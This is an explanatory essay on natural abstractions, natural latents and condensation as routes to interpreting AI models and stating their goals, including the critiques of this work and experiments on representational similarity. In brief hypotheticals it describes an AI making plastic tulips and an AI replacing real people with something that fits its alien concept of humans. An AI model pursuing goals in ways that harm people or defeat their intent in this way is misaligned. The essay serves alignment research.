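# How natural abstractions could help people read AI models and state AI goals in human terms

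## What natural abstractions are and what they are hoped to do

A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that many different kinds of mind would likely form if they lived in the same environment. The concept of a tulip is a likely example. People who know no botany can see two kinds of plant in a mixed heap of tulips and sunflowers, and some AI safety researchers suspect that an AI model trained on enough data about flowers would arrive at the same two kinds. The idea interests them because it might give people a way to read AI models, which is currently very hard to do.

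A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic that uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers until the network does well on its training data, but nobody writes the numbers, and they carry no labels. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that outsiders are often alarmed, and rightly, to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, the independent researcher John Wentworth called networks "giant tensors", meaning large arrays of numbers, too big for anyone to understand by looking. Even someone who has every number in a network cannot tell by reading them whether it represents tulips or, if it pursues a goal, what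 that goal is.

An *activation* is a number that a neural network computes while it processes an input. Each input, such as a photograph of a tulip, produces a long list of activations, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in that space, that researchers take to stand for one concept. An *ontology* is the whole set of concepts that a model or a person uses to represent the world.

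A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the observed data. *A visual guide to natural latents*, an introduction to the mathematics of the subject, illustrates this with tulips and sunflowers. Suppose someone measures only the height and colour of each plant. The sunflowers are yellow and mostly taller than 1.5 metres, and the tulips are red and shorter than one metre, so a plant's colour is a good guide to its height. The link is explained by a third variable, species, which the observer infers from the two measurements. Once you know that a plant is a tulip, its colour no longer helps you guess its height.

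The unit for this kind of help is the *bit*. One bit is the uncertainty removed by halving the number of equally likely possibilities. If a plant's height is equally likely to lie in any of ten bands, and its colour shows that the height is in one of the lower five, the colour supplies one bit of information about the height.

### Abstraction

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps the information needed to make some predictions. One can write it as a function F that takes a full description X of the system and returns a much smaller description, F(X).

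When a computer runs a program, far too many electrons move through its chips to track. An engineer can ignore nearly all of that detail, record only the voltages at various points on the chips, and still predict what the machine will do almost as well. She can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an ideal logic circuit. Each step discards an enormous amount of information but makes her predictions only slightly worse. Occasionally a chip misbehaves in a way that the logic diagram does not predict. The choice of what to discard matters a great deal, because a record of every thousandth electron would also be smaller than the full description but would be useless for predicting what the machine will do.

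Which details to keep depends on what someone wants to predict. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of a rock. Someone who wants to throw it needs to know how hard and heavy it is but can ignore its chemistry, which a geologist could not. The case for natural abstractions starts from physical systems in which purposes make much less difference. If purposes always mattered as much as they do with the rock, every mind might form concepts to suit its own purposes, and a machine with strange purposes might have strange concepts.

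The standard example of a natural abstraction is a gas in a box, which Wentworth returns to in *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly posts on his research. Every time two molecules collide, the collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities. The errors soon swamp everything the observer knew about the individual molecules. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so from then on these three numbers are all anyone can use to predict the motion of the gas. A human, an alien and a superintelligent machine would all end up with the same three numbers, however differently their minds work, because the behavior of the gas determines which information remains useful.

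### The hypothesis and where it came from

Wentworth told AXRP that he began with bacteria and financial markets, rather than with gases or AI. *E. coli* cells gather around a sugar cube dropped into their tray. Each cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises; when it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe such a cell as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their written models are equations for quantities of chemicals, and they have no method for deriving the cell's goals and world model from those equations. Wentworth found a similar gap in markets. An ideal market gives traders no way to extract free money, as one would expect of a perfectly consistent agent, yet the market as a whole does not maximise any single measure of value.

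In both cases people reason well about the system by treating it as an agent, even though they can't define the agent mathematically. One obstacle to defining it is that an agent needs a boundary between itself and its environment, and physics does not define one. Wentworth answered in the interview that the boundary is an abstraction, like a water bottle, so a theory of agents first requires a theory of abstraction.

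Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that most of the world resembles the gas. His hypothesis makes three claims. The first, *abstractability*, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second, *convergence*, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. The third, *human-compatibility*, is that these are the summaries people use in everyday thought and language.

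"Far away" covers more than distance in space. A mouse running from a cat has to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. Tracking how each of the cat's hairs moves wouldn't help, because those effects are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. Nearly anything else that interacts with the cat is in the same position, whatever its goals, so Wentworth expects minds with different goals to settle on similar summaries.

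He also sees a hint of convergence in how children learn words. A baby who has seen one or two apples and heard the word can usually pick out the next apple. A learner with no expectations about what words refer to would need far more examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures, and a rule for recognizing apples has to give a yes or a no for each one, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining rules, so narrowing them down to one would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore start with some expectation about which groupings are likely to have a word, and natural abstractions would explain where that expectation comes from.

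Convergence can mean several things. In 2023 Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner broke it into four claims, which they numbered 1a to 1d:

- **1a.** Most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. Of a turning gear, one mind may track the speed, another the temperature and another the mass. None of them tracks the jitter of one particular atom inside the gear.
- **1b.** These abstractions are roughly discrete. Speed is one and temperature is another, but some power of the speed multiplied by some power of the temperature is not. If every such mixture were as good as any other, concepts would shade into one another, and two minds could easily hold slightly different ones.
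- **1c.** Minds of a general kind can learn all of them. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it and acquires one after very few examples.
- **1d.** Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of minds that use natural abstractions.

Claim 1d includes Wentworth's human-compatibility claim and explicitly adds trained models. The converse does not follow, since there may be natural abstractions that no human has yet had reason to use. The claims also leave open how broad the class of "most minds" is. Wentworth guesses that it includes systems shaped by some local selection process, such as animals shaped by evolution and networks shaped by training.

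*The Plan* (2023), an earlier post in the yearly series, turns the hypothesis into a list of research questions: which structures in an environment many trained or evolved systems will use as internal concepts, when and why this happens, and how to detect such a concept in a given system. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have mostly worked on the physical side, asking what about a gas or a gear makes one summary of it better than all others. Their main result is the natural latent, a latent variable with two mathematical properties that let one mind's concept translate into another's. The other route is to train many networks and look inside them to see which concepts recur. Wentworth and Lorell understand that side less well, according to *The Plan* (2025). *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the programme has the equivalent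 of one to ten full-time researchers, though it also lists several related lines of work on whether networks converge.

### Reading a model and checking a goal

There are two things that people hope to do with a natural abstraction once they have one, and the tulip serves for both.

The first is to find out what a model represents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post by a newcomer to this research, pictures a human and a robot in front of the same tree. The question is whether both think of the tree as a thing, and whether they would mean the same thing if they talked about it. An engineer who opens up a trained model faces a similar question. If "tulip" is a natural abstraction, and the model has learned to make good predictions about gardens, then something inside it should play the role that the concept of a tulip plays for people, and the engineer knows what to look for. She would have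 little reason to expect the model to contain a less natural concept. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of things that were polite to do in Victorian society. An outsider could hardly learn this category from a few cases, because it depends almost entirely on the customs of one time and place. Naturalness also depends on the data. If someone painted all the world's tulips blue, a concept of tulips that relied on the colour red would have to change.

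The second use concerns goals. An agent can pursue only what its model of the world contains. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) illustrates this with an AI built to make paperclips, whose goal is defined by the number of paperclips in the world. That goal is meaningless unless the AI's model includes paperclips, and the essay acknowledges that nobody knows much about what it would take for a model to represent them. The visual guide gives the example of an owner who values tulips and asks an AI to maximise their number. The owner needs to be sure that the AI has learned the same abstraction of a tulip. If the AI's concept covers anything red, cup-shaped and on a green stem, nobody would notice the difference in an ordinary garden. But an AI with a factory might make millions of plastic tulips, which would satisfy the owner's request according to the AI's concept.

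Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a more serious version of the mismatch that would follow if natural abstraction failed. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would then care about its own alien concept of "humans", and would readily replace actual people with something that fitted the concept and needed fewer resources. Instructions in human language would not carry over faithfully either, because the AI could not represent what the words mean.

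If the hypothesis holds, researchers hope to use natural abstractions to state goals for AI and to explain trained models. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page by the Dovetail research group, gives a reason for each use. People state their values in human abstractions, so an AI that is to act on those values needs sufficiently precise versions of the same abstractions. Anyone who explains how a trained model works also has to translate its workings into concepts that people already have. In *The Plan* of 2023, Wentworth proposes to read a model's internal concepts, choose a goal that can be expressed in them and write that goal into the model. He calls this retargeting the search.

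### The argument, premise by premise

These hopes depend on a chain of claims that could fail at different points. Premises 1 and 2 below give reasons to expect familiar concepts even in a model that nobody has examined. Premises 3 and 4 have to hold before anyone can use those concepts to read a particular model. Premise 5 connects what a model represents to what it pursues, and premise 6 extends the argument from simple concepts such as tulips to the goals people would want a powerful AI to have.

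1. Some concepts are summaries that any mind must contain in some form if it predicts a given part of the world well, and mathematics can show when such a concept will translate from one mind to another.
2. Networks that different people train separately, with different designs and on different data, do form the same representations.
3. The concepts that machines form match human ones, so that a model's nearest counterpart to "tulip" covers the flowers that people call tulips.
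4. People can find the concept inside a particular trained model and tell it apart from its near neighbours.
5. People can state an AI's goal in terms of the concept, and can check that the AI is after tulips and not something that only resembles them.
6. What works for tulips works for human values too, or at least for the things that people value.

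## When a concept is guaranteed to translate between two minds

Good predictions do not prove that a model contains any particular concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can agree about everything anyone could observe and still have entirely different internal structures. A model might predict how every flower in a garden looks without containing anything that corresponds to species. The first premise of the argument is that some concepts avoid this problem, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a test for identifying them.

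### Two agents and two observations

Alice and Bob each build a model of the same environment. Both are Bayesian agents, meaning they express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability. The environment has two observable parts, X1 and X2, which could be the blossom and leaf of a flower. Alice and Bob agree on how likely every combination of blossom and leaf is. They may disagree about anything else, including other things they can observe.

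Alice and Bob each explain the link between blossom and leaf with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The two latents need not resemble each other. Alice wants to be sure that she could work out the value of her latent from the value of his, whatever latent he uses. If she can, his model contains her concept, at least in the sense that the value of his latent determines the value of hers.

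Wentworth and Lorell put one requirement on both agents. Each latent has to account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that the parts are independent of each other once the latent is known. This is *mediation*:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

The vertical bar means "given". Species mediates in this way between colour and height in a mix of tulips and sunflowers. The standard example is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help someone predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so a person who already knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from the early ones.

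Mediation alone is easy to achieve. A latent that recorded the position of every cell in the blossom would also mediate, because the blossom itself would then provide no further information. Bob's latent could therefore contain a lot of unnecessary detail and still meet the requirement.

The second condition is *redundancy*. A latent is redundant over the two parts if either part alone is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

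Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant over small patches of the bicycle's frame, since you can work out the colour from any one patch. Redundancy is easy to achieve on its own, because a variable that never changes can be worked out from anything.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. One example is the temperature of Wentworth's gas in a box, once the gas has reached equilibrium. If the gas is divided into chunks that are large compared with a molecule and not too close together, measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the redundancy condition holds. The mediation condition also holds because, as a result of the collisions, someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in another.

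Not every pair of things has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts always satisfy some constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2), and are independent once that shared value is known. If every combination of blossom and leaf has some chance of occurring, however small, then f1 and f2 must be constant and carry no information. Useful natural latents are therefore nearly always approximate, so it matters a good deal how the theory handles errors.

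### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between blossom and leaf, and Λ′ can be worked out from the blossom alone or from the leaf alone. Then anyone who knows Λ can also work out Λ′.

To see why, suppose Λ does not determine Λ′. Let Λ′ be a yes-or-no variable, with both answers still possible for some value of Λ. Then the blossom and the leaf could each indicate either answer. Since the two are independent given Λ, there is some chance that the blossom indicates yes while the leaf indicates no. But both reveal the same Λ′, so they can never disagree. Λ must therefore determine Λ′.

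If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and the setting requires Bob's latent to be a mediator. Alice is therefore guaranteed that Bob's latent determines hers, however strange his model is in other respects. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information and perhaps more. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other variable that either part alone reveals.

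The second theorem adds that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. The proof considers two odd latents that Bob could choose, the blossom itself and the leaf itself. The blossom mediates trivially because, once it is known, it gives no further information about the leaf. The leaf mediates for the same reason. The guarantee must hold for either choice, so Alice must be able to work out her latent from the blossom alone and from the leaf alone. This is the redundancy condition. Her latent already satisfies the mediation condition, so it is natural.

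The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse. Bob's latent may include the flower's age and the state of the soil as well as its species, so Alice's tulip is only part of it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other and they carry the same information. Through luck or a shared upbringing, two Victorians could also share a concept of politeness that is not a natural latent over anything, but they could not count on sharing it with a stranger whose model they had never examined.

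Even if a concept would translate, a mind might not form it as a separate concept. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions for why many minds would. A system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel should tend to send the smallest sufficient summary, which is the natural latent if one exists. A system that cannot rely on any single input should tend to track information available from many inputs. Experiments on networks would have to test whether training produces such systems.

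### How much error the guarantee can take

In practice a leaf is occasionally misleading, so the theory uses *entropy* to measure how far each condition is from holding. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. H(Λ′ | X1) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after someone looks at X1.

The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest amount of uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after looking at one part alone. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits that the two parts still reveal about each other once Λ is known. With these errors the first theorem becomes

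H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The bound comes from splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known into two parts. The first part would remain even if someone also looked at the blossom, and by redundancy it is at most ε_red. The second part is the information about Λ′ that the blossom would add. Because the leaf already determines Λ′ to within ε_red, the blossom can add at most ε_red plus whatever it reveals about the leaf once Λ is known, which mediation limits to ε_med. The total uncertainty is therefore at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

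Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. The medians are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 after 1,000 flips, so "close to fair" here means a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53. About 6% of the possible biases fall in that range, and for those the second batch leaves her with up to one bit of uncertainty about the first median. This suggests an average error of around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem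 then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

The bound actually falls back to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median with no error, so one of the two redundancy errors in the sum is zero. The example also shows that a variable can nearly meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. The median is close to redundant, but it is not a natural latent, because two batches with more heads than tails are still related. If the first came out 90% heads, the second probably did too.

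The same calculation can be done for a tulip, with invented numbers. Suppose a flower is a tulip or not with even odds, so there is one bit to learn. The blossom indicates the right answer 99% of the time, and so does the leaf, and their mistakes are independent. Mediation then holds exactly. The uncertainty that remains after looking at the blossom is

−0.01 × log₂(0.01) − 0.99 × log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

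and the leaf leaves the same amount. The bound is therefore about 0.16 bits. Whatever mediator Bob uses, it settles at least 0.84 of the one bit that separates tulips from other flowers. In the worst case that the bound allows, his latent would settle the matter for 84% of flowers and leave a coin toss for the other 16%, so that someone translating from his concept to Alice's would misjudge about 8% of them. Bob can easily do better. If he takes the blossom itself as his latent, the translator is wrong about one flower in a hundred.

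The guarantee weakens quickly as the parts become less reliable. If blossom and leaf are each wrong 11% of the time, each leaves about half a bit of uncertainty, and the bound reaches one bit, which is all the uncertainty there was to begin with. The theorem then guarantees nothing, even though a blossom that is right 89% of the time is still a good clue.

One remedy is to look at larger parts. A die's bias is much easier to estimate from 500 rolls than from one, so the bias is a good natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500. Wentworth and Lorell note that grouping observations this way usually gives much better bounds than applying the theorem to them one by one. Larger parts also help with the unreliable flower. If the first part consists of three petals and the second of three leaves, and each of the six is independently wrong 11% of the time, the bound falls from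 1 bit to about 0.32. How natural a concept is therefore depends partly on how much an observer sees at once.

### What Alice and Bob have to share

The theorems assume that the two agents make identical predictions about the two parts. Two networks trained on different photographs will not meet this assumption exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that when the predictions agree only approximately, the two conditions can fail to determine a shared latent, even for agents whose models are extremely close.

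In an invented example, Alice and Bob are looking at two computer files of a million random bits each. Alice believes the files are independent. Bob agrees, except that he allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that the second file is a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event therefore differ by at most 1 in 10,000. Yet Alice needs no latent variable, while Bob needs one that records the file's contents whenever there is a copy. This latent carries about 100 bits on average (a million bits, one time in 10,000), and Bob can work it out from either file alone with only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty. By the theory's standards it is a very good natural latent, but nothing in Alice's model corresponds to it.

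It is unclear how much this matters for flowers. In the discussion below *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader doubted that two agents with somewhat different training data would differ in such a contrived way. Another wasn't sure that natural latents should survive small changes of belief. Both points are fair, but they are guesses about what realistic disagreement looks like, and the theorem itself doesn't guarantee translation when beliefs differ slightly. Wentworth and Lorell offered a partial remedy in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), which grew out of asking what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. They prove that if a latent is natural over a blend of several probability distributions, and stays natural when the proportions of the blend change, then it is also natural over each distribution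 in the blend. An engineer could use this result as a stricter standard and trust only concepts that remain natural across many mixtures of data.

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. In 2023, Lang, Chan and Jenner made this one of their main objections to Wentworth's earlier work, because every definition of a natural abstraction he had proposed depended on such a division. In their example, two particles on a line are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If the system is described by the two positions, the information is redundant, because you can tell from either position which side both particles are on. Physicists often describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. You can then tell the side only from the centre of mass, so the redundancy disappears, even though the two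 descriptions contain the same information.

The same trick works on the tulip. The blossom scores +1 if it looks like a tulip's and −1 if it doesn't, and the leaf is scored the same way. An agent whose two "parts" were the sum and the difference of these scores could identify the species from the sum. The difference would be zero for nearly every flower of either kind, so it wouldn't help the agent tell them apart.

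Wentworth replied that the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up, because causes act locally. Neither ordinary processes nor an agent's senses mix together the states of five widely separated patches of space. Within a single patch, people can choose any variables they like, since the choice doesn't change the information in it. Jenner was not convinced. He considered the centre of mass a perfectly reasonable description, and pointed out that a long series of local changes of variables in overlapping patches can add up to a change that involves a great many variables.

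Wentworth's reply seems adequate for flowers, because blossoms and leaves occupy different places and any camera records them in different parts of the picture. It is less convincing for things without a location, such as a promise or an institution. The 2025 theorems do not resolve the dispute, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division into parts. They usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, but the mathematics does not require this.

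Finally, Bob's latents have to explain the entire connection between the parts. Bob meets this condition even if he has no species concept and predicts the leaf directly from the blossom, because the blossom then serves as his mediator. Problems arise if someone examines only some of Bob's latents, or if his model treats part of the connection as coincidence. Any connection left unexplained counts as mediation error. In the tulip example with 1% mistakes, blossom and leaf share about 0.86 bits. If the variable someone picks from Bob's model explains none of this, the bound is 0.86 + 0.16 bits, which is more than the one bit at stake, so the guarantee no longer holds. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a trained network must first find a set of internal quantities that explains the connection, and test in the network itself that it does.

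### Information that is there but out of reach

Even if all the assumptions hold, "Bob's latent determines Alice's" may be less useful than it sounds, because working out Alice's latent from Bob's could take too much computation. Lang, Chan and Jenner illustrated this problem with the one-way permutation, a rule from cryptography for scrambling a string of bits that is quick to apply but practically impossible to undo. Each scrambled string comes from only one original, so the two contain exactly the same information. Entropy doesn't measure the computation needed to extract that information, so by this measure the two strings are perfect translations of each other.

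Bob's latent could record the species in a form so scrambled that nobody could ever compute Alice's tulip concept from it, even though the theorem guarantees that her concept is a function of his latent. People who say that shared abstractions would make AI safer usually mean that someone could recognise the AI's concept of a tulip without great effort, which the theorems don't establish.

Wentworth agreed completely with this objection in 2023, replying that the representation of abstractions had been his main subject for the previous month and would probably remain so for a while. The 2025 theorems still work only with entropy, so the objection applies to them too. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents ensure translation in principle. They say that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

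Cryptographic scrambling is an extreme case. A network that represents species in order to predict leaves has to use that representation in later calculations, so the representation is unlikely to be encrypted. But a concept can be hard to read without being encrypted, and the theory does not predict how hard it will be to read in a trained network.

### From infinite chains to two observations

The 2025 theorems more fully address an older complaint, that Wentworth's early results concerned infinite systems. The best known of those results is the *telephone theorem*. It describes a chain of variables, X0, X1, X2 and so on, in which each one influences only the next, as in the game where children whisper a message down a line. The information that later variables carry about X0 can never grow and cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. From there on, each variable passes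 on what is left with almost no loss, and in the limit with none. Every later variable therefore carries the surviving information in full, as every chunk of a gas carries its temperature. This is an early form of the redundancy condition.

The theorem is exact only at infinite distance, but most concepts are useful at modest distances. Lang, Chan and Jenner gave the example of a turning gear, whose speed matters to somebody a few feet away. In another galaxy, noise has erased all information about that speed, so by the standard of infinite distance it is an irrelevant detail. They also asked whether abstraction at finite distances has separate levels or whether each level blends gradually into the next.

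Nate Soares, who had been working towards a similar theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, was harsher in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He had pressed Wentworth for the details of a related theorem and found that it required infinitely many variables, and that its conclusion was not the limit of any sensible result about finite cases. He wanted a theory that covered ordinary objects such as windows, which are finite in number. Soares shared Wentworth's hope and thought the theorem could probably be repaired, but he felt that Wentworth had oversold his results. Wentworth replied in the comments that the conversations had taken place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, and that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending the results to finite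 approximations.

The 2025 paper largely fixes this problem. Its theorems apply to as few as two observations and come with explicit error bounds, so anyone can put in the numbers for a particular flower and check whether the guarantee is still meaningful. The question of separate levels remains open.

Soares had a second complaint, about another of Wentworth's theorems, that the new theorems do not resolve. Some body of information could make distant parts of the world independent even if a small patch of the world did not provide a short, easily computed summary of what it reveals about that information. The theorem assumed that such summaries exist, and Soares thought its result depended almost entirely on this assumption. He wanted to know why the world so often allows them. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap that he had not paid enough attention to.

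Redundancy plays a similar role in the 2025 paper. The theorems describe what follows if the latent can be learned from each part of a system, which has to be checked for each system. They do not show that the world is full of natural latents, or that those it contains are small enough to be useful. Lang, Chan and Jenner had made the same point about the earlier theorems, and Wentworth accepted that he had once claimed too much for them. Even a concept that seems as natural as the number three can fail the redundancy condition. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, nobody can learn from the rug alone that there are three things.

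Soares guessed that once the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a huge number of natural abstractions, and a mind's design, training and goals will largely decide which ones it uses. The theorems are compatible with his guess. They guarantee that Alice's concept can be worked out from any latent of Bob's that explains the same two parts of the world, but not that Bob will ever take an interest in those parts.

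### Condensation, a rival account

A natural latent is a single variable, but a mind normally has many concepts that overlap and depend on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with all of these concepts at once. It also aims to show when different minds will arrive at the same concepts, but it starts from the question of how to store information so that it is easy to use.

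Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with questions from a known list, and clerks answer them by consulting notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks all his questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is only to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, so shelf space and the effort of working out the answers from the notebooks don't matter.

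The best arrangement is to put facts needed for several questions into shared notebooks. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, there should be one notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects. Ordinary compression works badly here because it packs everything into the shortest possible record, which the clerk must fetch in full to answer even the smallest question. Keeping a separate notebook for every question also works badly, because the clerk must fetch the same facts repeatedly for guests with several questions.

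For example, a flower bed contains three plants, which are equally likely to be all tulips or all sunflowers. Each plant's blossom is equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the others. A guest may ask for the species and state of one, two or all three plants. The table gives the number of bits the clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement of the notebooks | One plant | Two plants | Three plants |
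|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed record of the whole bed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate full record for each plant | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Species in a shared notebook, open or closed in one notebook per plant | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible (the information in the answers) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the arrangement with a notebook for species reaches the minimum for every possible guest. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a *perfect condensation*. The notebooks correspond to latent variables. The concept of species comes only from trying to fetch as little as possible. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski describes the aim as sorting information so that small portions are enough to answer typical questions.

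Eisenstat proved that two people who condense the same data well enough end up with corresponding concepts. If both condensations are perfect, any notebook in one person's library, together with every other notebook that has all of its tags and more, contains the same information as the matching set in the other person's library. For imperfect condensations, he proved a more general bound on how uncertain someone can remain about a notebook in one library if they know a suitable set of notebooks in the other.

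How closely two people's latents match depends on the data. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a class of nearly perfect condensations in which a latent can be recovered from any large enough share of the observations it contributes to. If the latents also contribute to clearly different sets of observations, each of one person's latents should match exactly one of the other's. Otherwise he expects only that a few latents in one system will determine each latent in the other. He says such theorems can be proved, but he has not yet set out full statements and proofs, and he would like better examples of where they apply.

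One of his own examples shows a looser match. In a random walk, a number goes up or down by one at every step. Someone can summarise a long walk by its value at some point near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. A second person who cuts the walk at slightly different points gets different variables. None of them equals any of the first person's variables, but a handful together nearly determine each of the first person's. Pictures of ordinary objects may well behave like this. One latent might describe the overall shape of a tree and another the shape of a branch. Anyone can infer the overall shape without looking at that branch if the tree is much larger, but when their sizes are closer, information about the two gets mixed up. An AI's counterpart to a human concept might then be spread over several of the AI's own concepts, and an engineer who expected a single counterpart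 would not find it.

The two theories are mathematically close. A natural latent over a set of observations yields a simple condensation, with one shared notebook for the latent and one notebook for the remaining details of each observation. The errors of the two conditions carry over. Agreement between exact natural latents is therefore a special case of agreement between condensations. The main difference is that a natural latent leaves out details that concern only one part, such as whether a particular blossom is open, while a condensation must store them too. According to Demski, Eisenstat dislikes the suggestion in Wentworth's work that there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to talk about what agents have in common. Demski says the mathematics of condensation does not reflect this preference, since under its conditions there is also a correct set of latents.

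Condensation is still open to the objections about encoding and the choice of variables. It ignores how long the clerk spends calculating, so a notebook in a practically unbreakable code counts as no worse than one in plain English. The theory also starts from a given list of questions, so two agents with different lists may end up with different notebooks. Demski adds that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately, and that the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial and is hard to justify except by its results. He still thinks the theory could help people interpret neural networks, for example by treating a network's activations as the data and condensing them into readable concepts.

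## Whether separately trained networks form the same representations

If Alice has a natural latent, she can work it out from Bob's model, but the theorems don't show whether training gives real networks such latents. The argument's second premise is that it does, at least often enough that networks with different designs and training data form the same representations.

The main reason to expect separately trained networks to form the same representations is that noise destroys most detail at a distance, which is why Wentworth's mouse can ignore the cat's hairs. A network that captions photographs and one that steers a robot round a garden have different tasks and different data, but the position of each cell in a petal is useless to both, and both would do better if they represented the flower's species.

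Wentworth and Lorell's two intuitions about which minds form natural latents also apply fairly directly to networks. A layer with a few thousand activations can't pass on every pixel of a large photograph, so short summaries are favoured. And if a fence sometimes hides the blossom and the edge of the picture sometimes cuts off the leaves, a network does better with a variable that satisfies the redundancy condition.

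Neither argument proves that training leads to natural latents. A very large network may have room for so much detail that it is under little pressure to form short summaries. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether separately trained networks form the same representations.

### How to compare two networks

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and score how similarly the networks arrange those inputs. This score measures their *representational similarity*. Researchers can't compare the networks activation by activation because activations come in an arbitrary order, so the 17th in one network has no connection with the 17th in another. The networks may also have different numbers of activations.

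One such score is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input i, researchers list the k inputs whose activations lie closest to it in network A, make the same list for network B, and count how many inputs appear on both:

overlap = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If six of a tulip photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that photograph scores 0.6. The distances to the neighbours don't affect the score. The method can also compare a vision model given photographs with a language model given their captions.

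*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, takes in the whole arrangement, distances included. For each network, researchers first subtract the average activations over all inputs, which leaves the ways in which each input is unusual. For every pair of inputs, they then multiply the two lists of activations together position by position and add up the results. The sum is large if both inputs are unusual in the same way and negative if they are unusual in opposite ways. This produces a square table for each network, K for one and L for the other, and CKA measures how well the tables match:

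CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

Identical tables give 1, and so do tables that differ only by a scale factor.

A CKA below 1 is compatible with the one-way translation that the theorems guarantee. For example, two networks might process four photographs: a tulip facing left, a tulip facing right, a bus facing left and a bus facing right. The first network has a single activation, which is +1 for tulips and −1 for buses. The second has the same activation plus another, which is +1 for left and −1 for right. The CKA between them is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the first network's concept can be read directly from the second network.

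A more direct test is *model stitching*, in which researchers join the front half of one network to the back half of another and train a small adapter to translate the activations at the join. If the combined network still performs its task, the translated activations must contain the information the back half needs. Stitching also gives evidence about how much computation a translation takes, which entropy doesn't measure.

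### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Most of the recent experiments test the proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), that networks form more similar representations as they become more capable, whatever their design, data or task. They proposed that this happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of the reality behind the data. Their main evidence was that the overlap of nearest neighbours between vision models and language models rose with the models' capability. When they measured similarity with CKA instead, they saw only a very weak trend, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

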